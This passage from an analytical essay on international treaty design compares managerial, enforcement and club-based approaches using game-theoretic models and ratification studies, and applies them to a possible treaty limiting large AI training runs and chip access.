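The successes that Chayes and Chayes described often involved threats too. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan could lawfully have exempted itself but accepted the ban. The head of its environment agency said it wanted to avoid isolation, but the United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan risked losing its chance to host the next conference. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

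Chayes and Chayes accepted coercion in the most serious cases, so they disagree with Downs mainly about how often such cases arise. Of their objections to sanctions, unequal treatment is probably the strongest in the case of an AI treaty. A smaller state that bought chips illegally could expect punishment, while few governments could bear the consequences of punishing either of the two largest AI powers.

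### The claim that membership changes what states want

Some scholars make a stronger claim than the managerial school does. They believe that states which meet regularly and exchange information come to want more cooperation than they did when they joined. Downs called them transformationalists. In his account they regard strong enforcement as harmful because it keeps states away and turns discussions into disputes. They derive four rules for designing a treaty:

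| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Admit all states, or nearly all | Governments with little interest in cooperation are the ones whose views most need to change |
| Start with soft duties and few, if any, targets or deadlines | Joining costs a government little |
| Require near-unanimity for decisions | Members know that the rules will not become stricter without their consent |
| Deal with failures through negotiation, without coercion | No government has to fear being forced to follow a rule it rejects, and all can speak more openly |

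The legal scholars Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, whom Downs counts among the transformationalists, argued that a soft approach builds confidence and encourages more states to take part. Some in this group would speak of "implementation" instead of "noncompliance", so that a shortfall does not immediately become a dispute.

Downs agreed that what states want can change, but thought that prices and technology usually explain these changes better than discussion does. Governments in the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies developed water-based ones. Arms control became easier when satellites let each side count the other's weapons without costly and controversial inspections. States also don't need to join a treaty to learn about a problem, because news media and campaigning groups inform non-members too. In AI, cheaper ways to check what a data centre is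 doing would make a limit on training easier to accept, but if training itself became cheaper, more states would have something to gain by breaking the limit.

Discussion also often fails to change anyone's mind. Downs cited the long negotiations between China and Taiwan, between the two Koreas, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, which show that governments can talk for decades without agreeing. But these disputes were over territory and sovereignty, where views may be unusually hard to change, so they do not show that discussion fails on technical subjects.

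Waiting for the most reluctant states also delays agreement among the willing ones. More than a hundred countries were ready to sign the 1997 treaty banning land mines, although Russia, China, India and Pakistan refused to take part. Under the transformationalist rules, the willing states should have kept talking until the others agreed to join. They went ahead instead, and Downs thought this sensible because many of them had serious land mine problems of their own.

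The near-unanimity rule is the hardest of the four to defend in the long run. It reassures governments when they join, but it lets a few block stricter rules later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and the WTO, raises the possibility that an organization that works by consensus becomes less able to promote cooperation as its membership grows, even if its first members faced no such trade-off. Under the WTO's consensus rule, a single member has been able to block appointments to the Appellate Body.

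### When a broad but shallow treaty does better

The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar recommendation without assuming that states' preferences change. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he considered what he called a consensus treaty, which every country with a stake in the problem joins. Countries still free ride under such a treaty, by doing too little rather than by staying out.

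Suppose ten similar states can each cut a pollutant. Every unit that any of them cuts is worth 1 point to each of the ten. A state that cuts x units gives up x² points, so each additional unit loses it more points than the last. Without a treaty, each state cuts only half a unit, because it would lose more points than it gained by cutting further. The ten would do best if each cut 5 units.

If members are free to leave, and the rest then choose the cuts that suit them best, no more than three states will stay together. In a group of four, each member would cut 2 units and get 7 points, but a member that left would get 7.75. The table compares the three-state treaty with two treaties that all ten states join. Its last column shows what a member would gain in one year by going back to a cut of half a unit while the others kept their promises.

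| Agreement | Cut by each member | Total cut by all ten states | Points for each member | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5 | 4.75 | none |
| Three members | 1.5 | 8 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Ten members, shallow | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Ten members, ideal | 5 | 50 | 25 | 20.25 |

The shallow treaty requires a third less of each member than the three-state treaty, but it achieves more in total and leaves its members better off. A small threat is also enough to deter cheating. If one state cheated, the other nine could cancel its gain by each cutting about 0.03 units less the following year. Under the ideal treaty, they would have to abandon nearly half their cuts for a year, which would hurt them too, so a state tempted to cheat might not believe the threat. Barrett concluded that deep treaties are hard to enforce partly because large punishments harm the countries that carry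 them out.

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett examined treaties in which countries choose the level of effort that gives them the greatest combined benefit, on condition that all of them join. He showed that countries will often do better with such a treaty than with a more demanding one that only some join, though this result relies on a somewhat weaker assumption about rational behaviour than usual.

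His argument applies best when the total cost of solving a problem falls as more countries help. He thought climate change was such a problem, because many countries have some cheap ways to cut emissions. Limits on the largest AI training runs are different because most states have no such runs to give up, so their membership would not reduce the burden on the few that do. And if any model above a certain size is dangerous, making every run slightly smaller may not remove the danger. The argument is more convincing for work that many countries can share, such as reporting accidents, checking who buys chips or refusing to host prohibited training.

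### A framework convention for AI

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether governments should regulate AI through a framework convention and later protocols instead of a separate treaty for each problem. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, one of the first binding agreements on AI, is already called a framework convention.

Villalobos and Maas concluded that a framework convention may be the most practical way to govern AI internationally. They warned, however, that a text made up entirely of principles could prove ineffective, as many earlier framework conventions had. They instead favoured a hybrid that covers a wide range of AI issues and contains specific duties, with ways of carrying them out, on matters where states already agree.

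This would give members definite duties from the start. But governments usually agree most easily to rules they have little reason to break. Members could therefore keep the first duties with little effect on the largest developers, and the difficult limits would be left to the protocols. Each protocol would need its own ratifications, and a state that disliked one could refuse to join it.

Some treaties reduce this problem by putting technical rules in an annex that members can change by vote, though each state can often opt out of a change. An AI convention could put its computation threshold in such an annex and lower it as algorithms improved. The United States and China might be reluctant to let other states vote on a limit that affected them most. Requiring a near-unanimous vote, however, would let any small group of members block a change.

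### Including states that build no advanced models

Another argument for wide membership applies even to states that can contribute little. An accident or a deliberate attack involving an advanced model could harm people in countries that had no part in building it. A few powers could also agree on who may buy advanced chips, and so determine which countries can develop their own AI industry. Governments that had no say in such rules would have good reason to call them unfair. Villalobos and Maas mention existing criticism that voluntary initiatives among small groups of countries may be too weak or leave too many states out.

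Excluding states could also make an agreement less effective. Developers might move their data centres to a country outside it, or smugglers might send chips through one. If the excluded governments saw the agreement as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, they would have little reason to help prevent either. Downs, who preferred to start with a small membership, admitted that excluded states might later refuse to join an institution they had no part in creating.

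Weaker states can gain influence in wide negotiations by acting together. Chayes and Chayes describe how landlocked and other geographically disadvantaged countries, including Switzerland, Nepal and Bolivia, formed a group that held a crucial position in the law of the sea talks. Small island states did something similar in the climate negotiations. Such groups make talks more representative, but they also give more governments the power to delay the talks or demand concessions.

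A framework convention could give these states a say without requiring their agreement on every decision. Nearly all countries would negotiate the general principles and receive reports and technical help, while a protocol on large training runs would bind only the states able to carry them out. The other members would still depend on a few governments to set the limit on training runs and comply with it.

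## The case for rewarding members and penalising outsiders

The third position, held mostly by economists, is that a treaty can have both demanding rules and many members if states are worse off outside it than inside. Members can arrange this by reserving a benefit for themselves, such as low tariffs, or by penalising outsiders. A government deciding whether to join compares how it would fare inside and outside the treaty, so it responds to a lost benefit much as it responds to a penalty.

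### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Economists first worked out what happens without such incentives. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) credits the main result to Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and to Scott Barrett in 1994. The earlier example of ten states that cut a pollutant was one case of this result.

In the general version, N identical states each choose an amount of restraint, q. This could be a cut in emissions or in the size of AI training runs. Every unit of restraint, whoever provides it, is worth b to each state. A state's own restraint costs it cq²/2. If Q is the total restraint of all N states, a state's payoff is

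bQ − cq²/2

A state acting alone adds restraint until the next unit costs it as much as it gains, which happens at q = b/c. The k members of a coalition maximise their joint payoff, so they count what each unit is worth to all of them and choose q = kb/c. Outsiders still choose b/c. In units of b²/c, the payoffs are then

member: k²/2 + N − k

outsider: k² + N − k − 1/2

When a member leaves, the other k − 1 reduce their restraint to (k − 1)b/c each, because they no longer count what it is worth to the leaver. The leaver's gain is the outsider's payoff with k − 1 members, minus the payoff it had as one of k members:

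(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for every larger coalition, so at most three states stay together. The limit does not depend on N, b or c. If restraint becomes more valuable, cooperation is worth more, but so is free riding. For ten states, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff for each member | Payoff for one that leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
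| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

With no agreement, each state gets 9.5.

Members of a coalition do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes as an implicit carrot and stick. In a large coalition, the loss from leaving is too small to deter a state. A state that leaves a group of ten saves 49.5 points in costs and loses 18 points, 9 because the other nine members each provide one unit less and 9 because it provides nine units less itself. Patience does not help either. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, lets states negotiate repeatedly over both emissions and investment in clean technology, and still finds that no more than three will cooperate.

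### Threatening to end the treaty

In theory, a clause voiding the treaty as soon as anyone leaves could hold any number of states together, with no apparent downside. Under the clause, a state that left would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it would prefer to stay and get 50.

But if one state leaves anyway, the other nine get 9.5 each if they apply the clause and 41.5 each if they ignore it and carry on as a group of nine. The tenth state can predict that the others will carry on, so the clause does not deter it. The threat is more credible in a treaty between two states, like the one in the tariff model, because no agreement is left to preserve once one of them leaves.

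Barrett (1997) generalised this point in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. He required that the states responsible for a punishment prefer, as a group, to carry it out, since otherwise they would agree to overlook the offence. The more members a treaty has, the more they lose by abandoning it to punish one state. He concluded that a treaty without outside penalties could sustain full cooperation among all countries only when they had little to gain from cooperating.

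Barrett also used the model to comment on the dispute between the managerial and enforcement schools. He thought Chayes and Chayes had considered compliance but not free riding, while Downs and colleagues had treated the two as one problem. When he assumed that every state keeps any treaty it joins, deep cooperation still failed, because states could choose not to join. A penalty large enough to stop a state leaving would also stop it cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes that others can see the breach. A member that secretly exceeded a limit on AI training could gain from the breach and keep the benefits of membership, so it could do better than a state that left openly.

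Harstad found one threat that the remaining members would want to carry out. It applies when a treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If an expected member stays away, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. They also invest less, because a country with more clean technology will have to make larger cuts in the next round. This hurts the absent country too, and under some conditions the prospect keeps every country in the treaty. An AI agreement could also run for short periods while an important state was missing, but developers might spend those periods preparing for the limits to end.

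### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty of 31.5 on a state that leaves cancels its gain and keeps all ten in. If the other nine share the task equally, each has to impose a loss of only 3.5. They have some reason to do so, because each would get 50 instead of 41.5 with the tenth state back in. Each could therefore spend up to 8.5 on the penalty for every year that the absence would otherwise last, but it would not spend that on a penalty the outsider was willing to endure indefinitely.

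A reward of 31.5 for each member would have the same effect on a state's decision. But a penalty that works never has to be imposed, while somebody has to supply the rewards for as long as the treaty lasts. For ten members, the rewards would come to 315 a year, out of a total gain from cooperation of 405. Rewards therefore make most sense when they take few resources to provide and are easy to withhold. They may also be more useful at the start. In the model from *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy was to reward cooperation while it was rare and switch to punishment once it was common.

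Payments between states are another possible reward. Dutta and Mateen (2024), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, found that a club that would otherwise be limited to two or three countries could grow to at least half of all countries if members paid non-members. However, states can reopen an agreement on how to divide money. Suppose three states share a surplus of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that members pay into and receive refunds from according to how much they cut emissions. A similar deposit for AI would have to be very large to influence a government that expected a decisive lead.

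The size of the penalty also depends on how demanding the treaty is. Negotiators often fix an obligation first and then invite states to accept it. Suppose a treaty requires q units of restraint from each of the ten states, measured in units of b/c, and the others carry on unchanged if one leaves. The leaver then gains (q − 1)²/2:

| Restraint required of each member | Payoff for each if all ten join | Penalty needed to keep them in |
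|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 48 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 40.5 |

A treaty that requires half the ideal restraint needs about a fifth of the penalty, yet it delivers more than two thirds of the gain. Negotiators who can impose only a modest penalty would do better to ask for moderate restraint than to insist on the ideal level.

Penalties can also mean that outsiders join only once a treaty has enough members. Under the treaty that requires 5 units, a state loses 8 points by joining, however many others have joined. Suppose each member imposes a loss of 2.5 on every outsider. With three members, an outsider loses 7.5, which is less than the loss from joining, so nobody else joins. With four, an outsider loses 10, so a fifth state joins, then a sixth, until all ten are in. Four states committed to founding the treaty would therefore be enough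 to bring in the other six.

### Climate clubs

The best-known proposal of this kind, from Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), is a climate treaty whose members would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated it for fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

Without a tariff, no region joined, and a coalition that started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol always collapsed. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains. But at $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and the club was too small for its tariffs to hurt outsiders much. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than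 under the $50 one.

He gave the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a price of $25. It would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining without tariffs, but gain $44.1 billion with a 4 percent tariff. Much of the difference comes from the tariffs it could charge as a member, worth $36.7 billion a year, while the tariffs it would face as an outsider would cost it $15.6 billion. As other countries joined, the income from tariffs would shrink, but the cost of being left out would grow.

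Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a tax on the carbon in imports misses most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a tax would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. The European Union began charging for the carbon in some imports in 2026. According to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, EU institutions also see the charge as a way to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimated that even ideal border taxes of this kind would cut world emissions by only 1.3 percent beyond what countries' own carbon taxes achieved.

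They found that a club could do far more, but how much depended on who founded it. With the European Union as the only founder, every country would join at a carbon price of up to $36, and emissions would fall by 13.4 percent. If the United States was also a founder, the highest price that every country would accept rose to $53, and the reduction rose to 18.6 percent. Adding China as a third founder raised the figures to $89 and 28 percent, compared with a 41 percent reduction under an ideal worldwide tax. The order in which countries joined reflected their trade. With two founders, Canada and Turkey were among the first to join, China joined much later, and India and Australia joined last.

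Some states may stay out however high the tariff is. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, found that the best combination of members, carbon price and tariff for the world was a price of $110 and a tariff of 50 percent, with nearly every country inside except several fossil fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries would lose a great deal from a carbon tax, and some of them gain little from trade, which limits how much tariffs can hurt them. When Bourany added tariffs on oil and gas, all of them joined, and the club could raise its carbon price to $130, the level he considered best for the world without free riding.

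Iverson would let most countries join on easier terms. In his tiered club, the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price for themselves, and other countries avoid tariffs by setting a price 43 percent as high. He estimated that this would achieve 32 percent of the ideal reduction in emissions. An ordinary club of the same two members would achieve 9 percent if nobody else joined, compared with the 7 percent expected without any agreement. The two leaders do more in a tiered club because raising their own price also raises everyone else's.

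Nordhaus (2021), in *Climate Club Futures*, extended his model over many periods and found that neither trade penalties nor rapid progress in clean technology would be enough alone to meet ambitious climate goals, but that the two together could. Penalties work better when technology makes compliance cheaper. Progress in AI may instead make penalties less effective, because states could be more reluctant to give up training more capable models.

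All of these results come from simulations in which governments calculate their national interest correctly. Across the simulations, penalties can expand the membership of a moderately demanding treaty, but the results differ on how demanding it can become before states leave. The closest real precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### What an AI club could offer

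A club needs a benefit that members can share and outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere. The most obvious one for AI is access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would need effective regulation of advanced AI to keep buying the best chips. AI companies have to buy each new generation to remain competitive, so losing access would hurt even a state with a large stock of chips. Only a small group of countries would need to take an active part, since few make the chips or the equipment to produce them.

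Denying chips also has an advantage over a tariff, because it reduces the danger even if the outsider never joins. A country that pays a carbon tariff can go on polluting as before, but a developer without new chips will find it harder to train large models. However, members would receive as a reward the equipment that an agreement on training is meant to control, so they would need to accept checks on how they used it.

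Members could also share advanced models with each other. A company that provides a model over the internet can cut off customers in an outsider state within hours, but it cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download. A state that builds its own leading models would also lose little if it were denied access to other countries' models.

Members could also restrict outsiders' access to their markets. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international body that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The restriction would matter most to countries whose companies sell AI abroad. If it depended only on the product, as it does under the European Union's AI Act, it would share the weakness of a carbon tax on imports, since a developer could sell a compliant model abroad and train a more dangerous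 one at home. A restriction that depended on the whole country's conduct would be more effective.

Withholding safety research from outsiders could harm members too, because an outsider might train a powerful model without knowing how to control it and cause an accident that affects them. It would make more sense to publish most safety findings and reserve other advantages for members, such as posts in a joint laboratory. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include such posts.

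These benefits would probably attract most countries, because a state with no large training runs gives up little by promising not to conduct any. The United States and China would give up the most and can most easily do without the club. A tiered agreement would suit this difference, with the leading developers limiting their own training and other members only having to prevent the resale of chips and refuse to host prohibited runs. But the leading states would still need a reason to restrain themselves. When Iverson assumed that the leaders of his climate club did not cooperate, perhaps because one of them was too big to punish, the reduction in emissions fell by half.

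The calculation also changes if states are racing. In the model of ten states, an outsider benefits only from the others' restraint. If being the only state to train very large models were worth another 20 points, the penalty needed to keep a state in the agreement would rise from 31.5 to 51.5. Partial success may also be worth less than it is for climate change. Nine countries that cut their emissions slow climate change even if a tenth does not, but a single outsider might train a model dangerous enough to cancel most of what the others had achieved. Nordhaus acknowledged that his model did not cover damage that becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold.

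### Self-sufficiency and rival blocs

Penalties weaken as outsiders find substitutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that controls on chips encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and efforts to build a domestic supply. Suppose a ban does 40 points of harm to an outsider in its first year, and the outsider's own industry reduces that harm by a tenth each year. After three years the harm is about 29 points, less than the 31.5 needed to keep a tenth state in the agreement. Even an unused threat can have this effect, because a government that fears losing its supply may start building factories while still a member.

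The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If these controls stayed in place whether or not China joined an agreement, China would lose no access to chips by staying out. The incentive to join would have to be an offer to relax the controls, and American officials would have to believe that the agreement made this safe.

Outsiders can also form their own bloc. Nordhaus assumed that countries would choose whether to join a single climate treaty, but governments already sponsor competing AI institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two approaches. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, presents itself as a community with shared democratic values. China's initiatives emphasise sovereignty, development and wider access to the technology, and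 aim to attract as many countries as possible. If one bloc withheld chips or models to enforce a limit on training, the other could supply its own without requiring the limit. Even inferior chips would weaken the penalty, and the second bloc would gain members by asking less of them.

An agreement that included both the United States and China from the start would avoid much of this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the two countries the first members of its governing council. Together they could put great pressure on other countries, but each would face little pressure except from the other.

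### Retaliation, trade law and the cost to members

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let them respond with the tariffs that suited them best and still found that every country would join, provided the carbon price was not too high. In Bourany's model, retaliation gives countries more reason to leave a club that combines a high carbon tax with moderate tariffs. But it raises the cost of a trade war for both sides, so a club that is already large can threaten one to get the remaining countries to join. A small club has less protection from retaliation. If the United States and its allies denied chips to an outsider such as China, China could restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

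Trade law is a further obstacle, since WTO rules generally forbid members from treating one member's goods worse than another's. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend the rules to permit climate tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Mavroidis and Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, regard this as unrealistic, because the only two amendments so far took about twenty years to become law. They believe a club could instead use an existing exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, if its members also acted at home and accepted any effective method of cutting emissions. They admit this raises unsettled legal questions.

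An AI club would more likely rely on the exceptions for protecting human life or essential security interests than on the one for conserving natural resources, which would be hard to invoke. An objecting state could challenge the club before a WTO panel, but the members could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. If the members complained about retaliation, the retaliating state could block a ruling in the same way. Nordhaus warned that tying a treaty to trade could damage a trading system that took decades to build, and thought governments should do it only if the benefits justified the risk. Governments that consider advanced AI a threat to human survival would probably accept that risk, but others might see the safety argument as an excuse for protecting their rivals' industries.

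Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. This is fairly easy with a small tariff, which in Nordhaus's model leaves the country charging it better off. A ban on chip exports leaves the member worse off because it loses sales. The loss would fall mainly on the few countries that make chips and the machines to produce them, while every member would benefit from the pressure on the outsider. Each producer would therefore prefer to keep selling while the others stop, which is another free-rider problem.

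Members could compensate the producers from a common fund. They could also tax exports to outsiders instead of banning them, as Mavroidis and Tarr suggest for carbon-intensive goods. A tax would bring in revenue, but outsiders willing to pay it could keep training. A ban would put more pressure on outsiders, but chip companies would press their governments to end it. An outsider that expected the companies to succeed could wait, and if sales resumed, existing members would learn that they could leave without losing access to chips for long.

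## Do enforcement clauses keep states from joining?

Cutting off outsiders gives states a reason to join a treaty, but members also face penalties for breaking its rules. Those penalties must be large enough to deter cheating without driving away states that intend to comply. Whether any penalty can do both depends largely on how well members can tell cheating states from compliant ones.

### The range of workable penalties

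Let V be the value of membership to a government, compared with staying out, and C the cost of complying. A member that cheats avoids C and gains a further G, such as a lead over rivals that are still keeping the rules. The other members punish a cheat with probability p, but they also make mistakes, and punish an honest member with probability q. If the penalty is F, a government can expect these payoffs:

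stay out: 0

join and comply: V − C − qF

join and cheat: V + G − pF

Complying is better than cheating if

F > (C + G) / (p − q)

and better than staying out if

F < (V − C) / q

Suppose V is 10, C is 4, G is 5 and q is 0.05. An honest state gains 6 from membership before allowing for mistakes, so it will accept any penalty below 120. If members punish half of all cheats (p = 0.5), any penalty above 20 deters cheating, so negotiators can choose any figure between 20 and 120. The smallest penalty that deters cheating rises as detection gets worse, and it reaches 120 when p falls to 0.125. Below that point, any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest states from joining.

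| Chance of punishing a cheat | Workable penalties if members wrongly punish 5 percent of honest states | Workable penalties if they wrongly punish 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 to 120 | 18 to 600 |
| 25 percent | 45 to 120 | 38 to 600 |
| 15 percent | 90 to 120 | 64 to 600 |
| 10 percent | none | 100 to 600 |
| 2 percent | none | none |

In general, a workable penalty exists only if p/q is greater than (V + G)/(V − C). With these numbers, a cheat must be more than two and a half times as likely to be punished as an honest member. If members never punished the innocent, no penalty would be too large for an honest state to accept, and negotiators could make up for poor detection with harsher penalties. Much of the conflict between enforcement and membership therefore comes from missed breaches and false accusations.

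A stricter standard of proof can help even though it lets more cheaters go unpunished. Suppose it lowers the chance of punishing a cheater from 50 to 40 percent, and the chance of punishing an honest member from 5 to 1 percent. The range of workable penalties then widens from 20–120 to 23–600. Downs expected governments to use such standards too rarely, because leaders who wait for more proof can be accused of ignoring other states' violations.

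Even good evidence may not be enough. If a lead in AI raised G from 5 to 50, the smallest penalty that deters cheating would rise to 120 even if half of all cheats were punished, which would leave negotiators no room. Penalizing states that stay out would create room by making membership more valuable by comparison. If a state lost 6 points by staying out, it would accept penalties of up to 240 as a member.

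### Governments that may need to break the rules

The honest state in this example expects to comply every year, but few governments can be that certain. Suppose the same government sees a one-in-ten chance each year of a crisis in which the burden of complying would rise from 4 to 60, and it would break the rules. If members punish half of all breaches, the largest penalty it will accept falls from 120 to about 73. Better detection makes this government more reluctant to join, because it expects to break the rules eventually. If members punished 90 percent of breaches, its limit would fall to about 51.

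Governments may therefore keep penalties low on purpose, as insurance. Downs thought GATT members had done this so that they could protect an industry in a recession. They could have written an exception for emergencies instead, but they did not know exactly when they would need it, and they feared that rivals would exploit a clause that allowed breaches on demand. A moderate penalty lets a member breach the agreement if it is willing to accept the penalty, and each member accepts that its partners will sometimes do so.

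This kind of insurance would be riskier in an AI agreement. A government can lower a tariff again after a recession, but it cannot undo what rivals or its own developers have learned from a prohibited training run. It might also most want to break the rules during a crisis in which it feared losing a race, which is when a breach would do the most damage to the agreement.

An escape clause separates emergencies from cheating by letting a member openly suspend particular duties for a time while remaining in the treaty. If the government in the example could do this in a crisis and keep half the value of membership, it would join even with a penalty of 100 for other breaches. It would still be hard to stop members from inventing emergencies.

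A withdrawal clause is blunter than an escape clause, because a state that leaves gives up the benefits of membership along with the duties. It is also much more common. In the random sample of agreements studied in *The Continent of International Law*, 70 percent have withdrawal clauses and 19 percent have escape clauses. Koremenos found that withdrawal clauses vary systematically in how much notice they require and how soon a member can use them, although some scholars dismiss them as text that nobody thinks much about.

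Flexibility may matter most to weak states. Many environmental treaties create a conference of all the parties, which makes further decisions after the treaty is in force. *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* (Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock, 2021) argues that powerful states find it hard to promise credibly that they will not abuse their position in such a conference, and that escape and withdrawal clauses can help manage the resulting uncertainty.

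The evidence that flexibility attracts members is mixed. In *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, a study of the 1992 framework convention on climate change and the Kyoto Protocol, von Stein (2008) found that harder commitments may deter the states whose conduct is furthest from what a treaty requires. One flexibility provision clearly made ratification more likely, but a second tended to make it less likely. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on ratification, considered the results hard to generalize because the study covered only these two treaties.

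*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used a much larger sample of 619 agreements. It scored each agreement from 0 to 3 for flexibility within the treaty, such as the right to make reservations or claim exceptions. Between 2004 and 2014, each extra point doubled the odds that a state would sign.

Easier exit, however, did not make states more likely to sign. Compared with agreements that required exactly a year's notice to leave, those that required less had much lower odds of being signed. Those that required more had about ten times the odds, perhaps because long notice protects members against a partner leaving suddenly. This result is a poor basis for a general rule, because only about 2 percent of the agreements required more than a year's notice, and in the previous decade states had been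 less likely to sign such agreements.

### What 211 environmental treaties show

The most direct test of whether enforcement clauses keep states from joining comes from Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* They counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties had received by 2006. The treaties were open to every country, but the totals ranged from 1 to 180. They recorded whether each treaty's text had features such as quantified targets or an enforcement mechanism, then estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each feature, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

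The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

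Quantified targets reduced ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement had no statistically significant effect. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. Some caution is warranted because the ranges are consistent with enforcement clauses reducing a treaty's membership by a fifth. But they suggest that the kind of clause found in these treaties does not keep most states away.

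Dispute settlement may have helped because it gives governments a known way to resolve disagreements about what a treaty means. Treaties that sent disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, attracted significantly more members, but elaborate procedures within the treaty had no significant effect. The 1992 climate convention, for example, only urges parties to take a dispute to the court if they cannot settle it by negotiation, so a reluctant government has little to fear from the clause.

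Bernauer and colleagues also checked whether states preferred treaties that required unanimous decisions. They found no significant effect, which counts against the transformationalist view that governments need the reassurance of near-unanimity before they join.

Assistance to developing countries had by far the largest effect. In the study's model, it increases ratifications by 648 percent, so a treaty that would otherwise have attracted 20 would attract about 150. Assistance can persuade a government that could not otherwise afford to comply, and its effect was stronger among the poorest countries. But negotiators are more likely to offer assistance when they already want developing countries to join, and they also put more effort into recruiting them. The estimate therefore probably exaggerates what a fund would add to a treaty that few developing countries wanted.

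The Kyoto Protocol combined quantified targets with monitoring and enforcement, and it had 109 ratifications, while the model predicted 64. But its targets applied only to a listed group of industrialized countries, so most of the countries that could ratify it did not have to accept a target. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compared the United States and Australia, which had not ratified the protocol, with countries that had, and found stronger domestic opposition where the targets were more demanding.

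Bernauer and colleagues note Gilligan's theoretical result that a treaty need not become shallower as it gains members if those members can accept different levels of obligation. Depth and wide membership conflict when every member has to meet the same standard. An AI treaty that limited only the largest developers could collect many ratifications from countries with nothing to limit, so the number of ratifications would be weak evidence of the treaty's appeal to the United States or China.

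### Why a similar study found that hard treaties deter states

Spilker and Koubi, who also co-wrote the 2013 study, reached a less encouraging result with much of the same data. Their 2016 paper, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, examined 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that the odds of ratification were about 24 percent lower for "hard" treaties than for "soft" ones.

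Much of the difference comes from how Spilker and Koubi defined a hard treaty. A treaty qualified if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. A treaty could therefore be hard without any enforcement. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the convention on desertification and the main treaty on pollution from ships all qualified because they had targets and dispute settlement. In the earlier study, targets were the only one of these features that reduced ratifications, so targets may explain much of Spilker and Koubi's result. They obtained similar results when they required only one feature or all three, but neither test isolates the effect of enforcement.

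The two studies also measured different things. Bernauer and colleagues counted a treaty's total ratifications by 2006. Spilker and Koubi followed each country-treaty pair year by year until the country ratified, which gave them more than half a million observations. This let them detect delays even by states that eventually joined, and control for each country's income, political system and trade.

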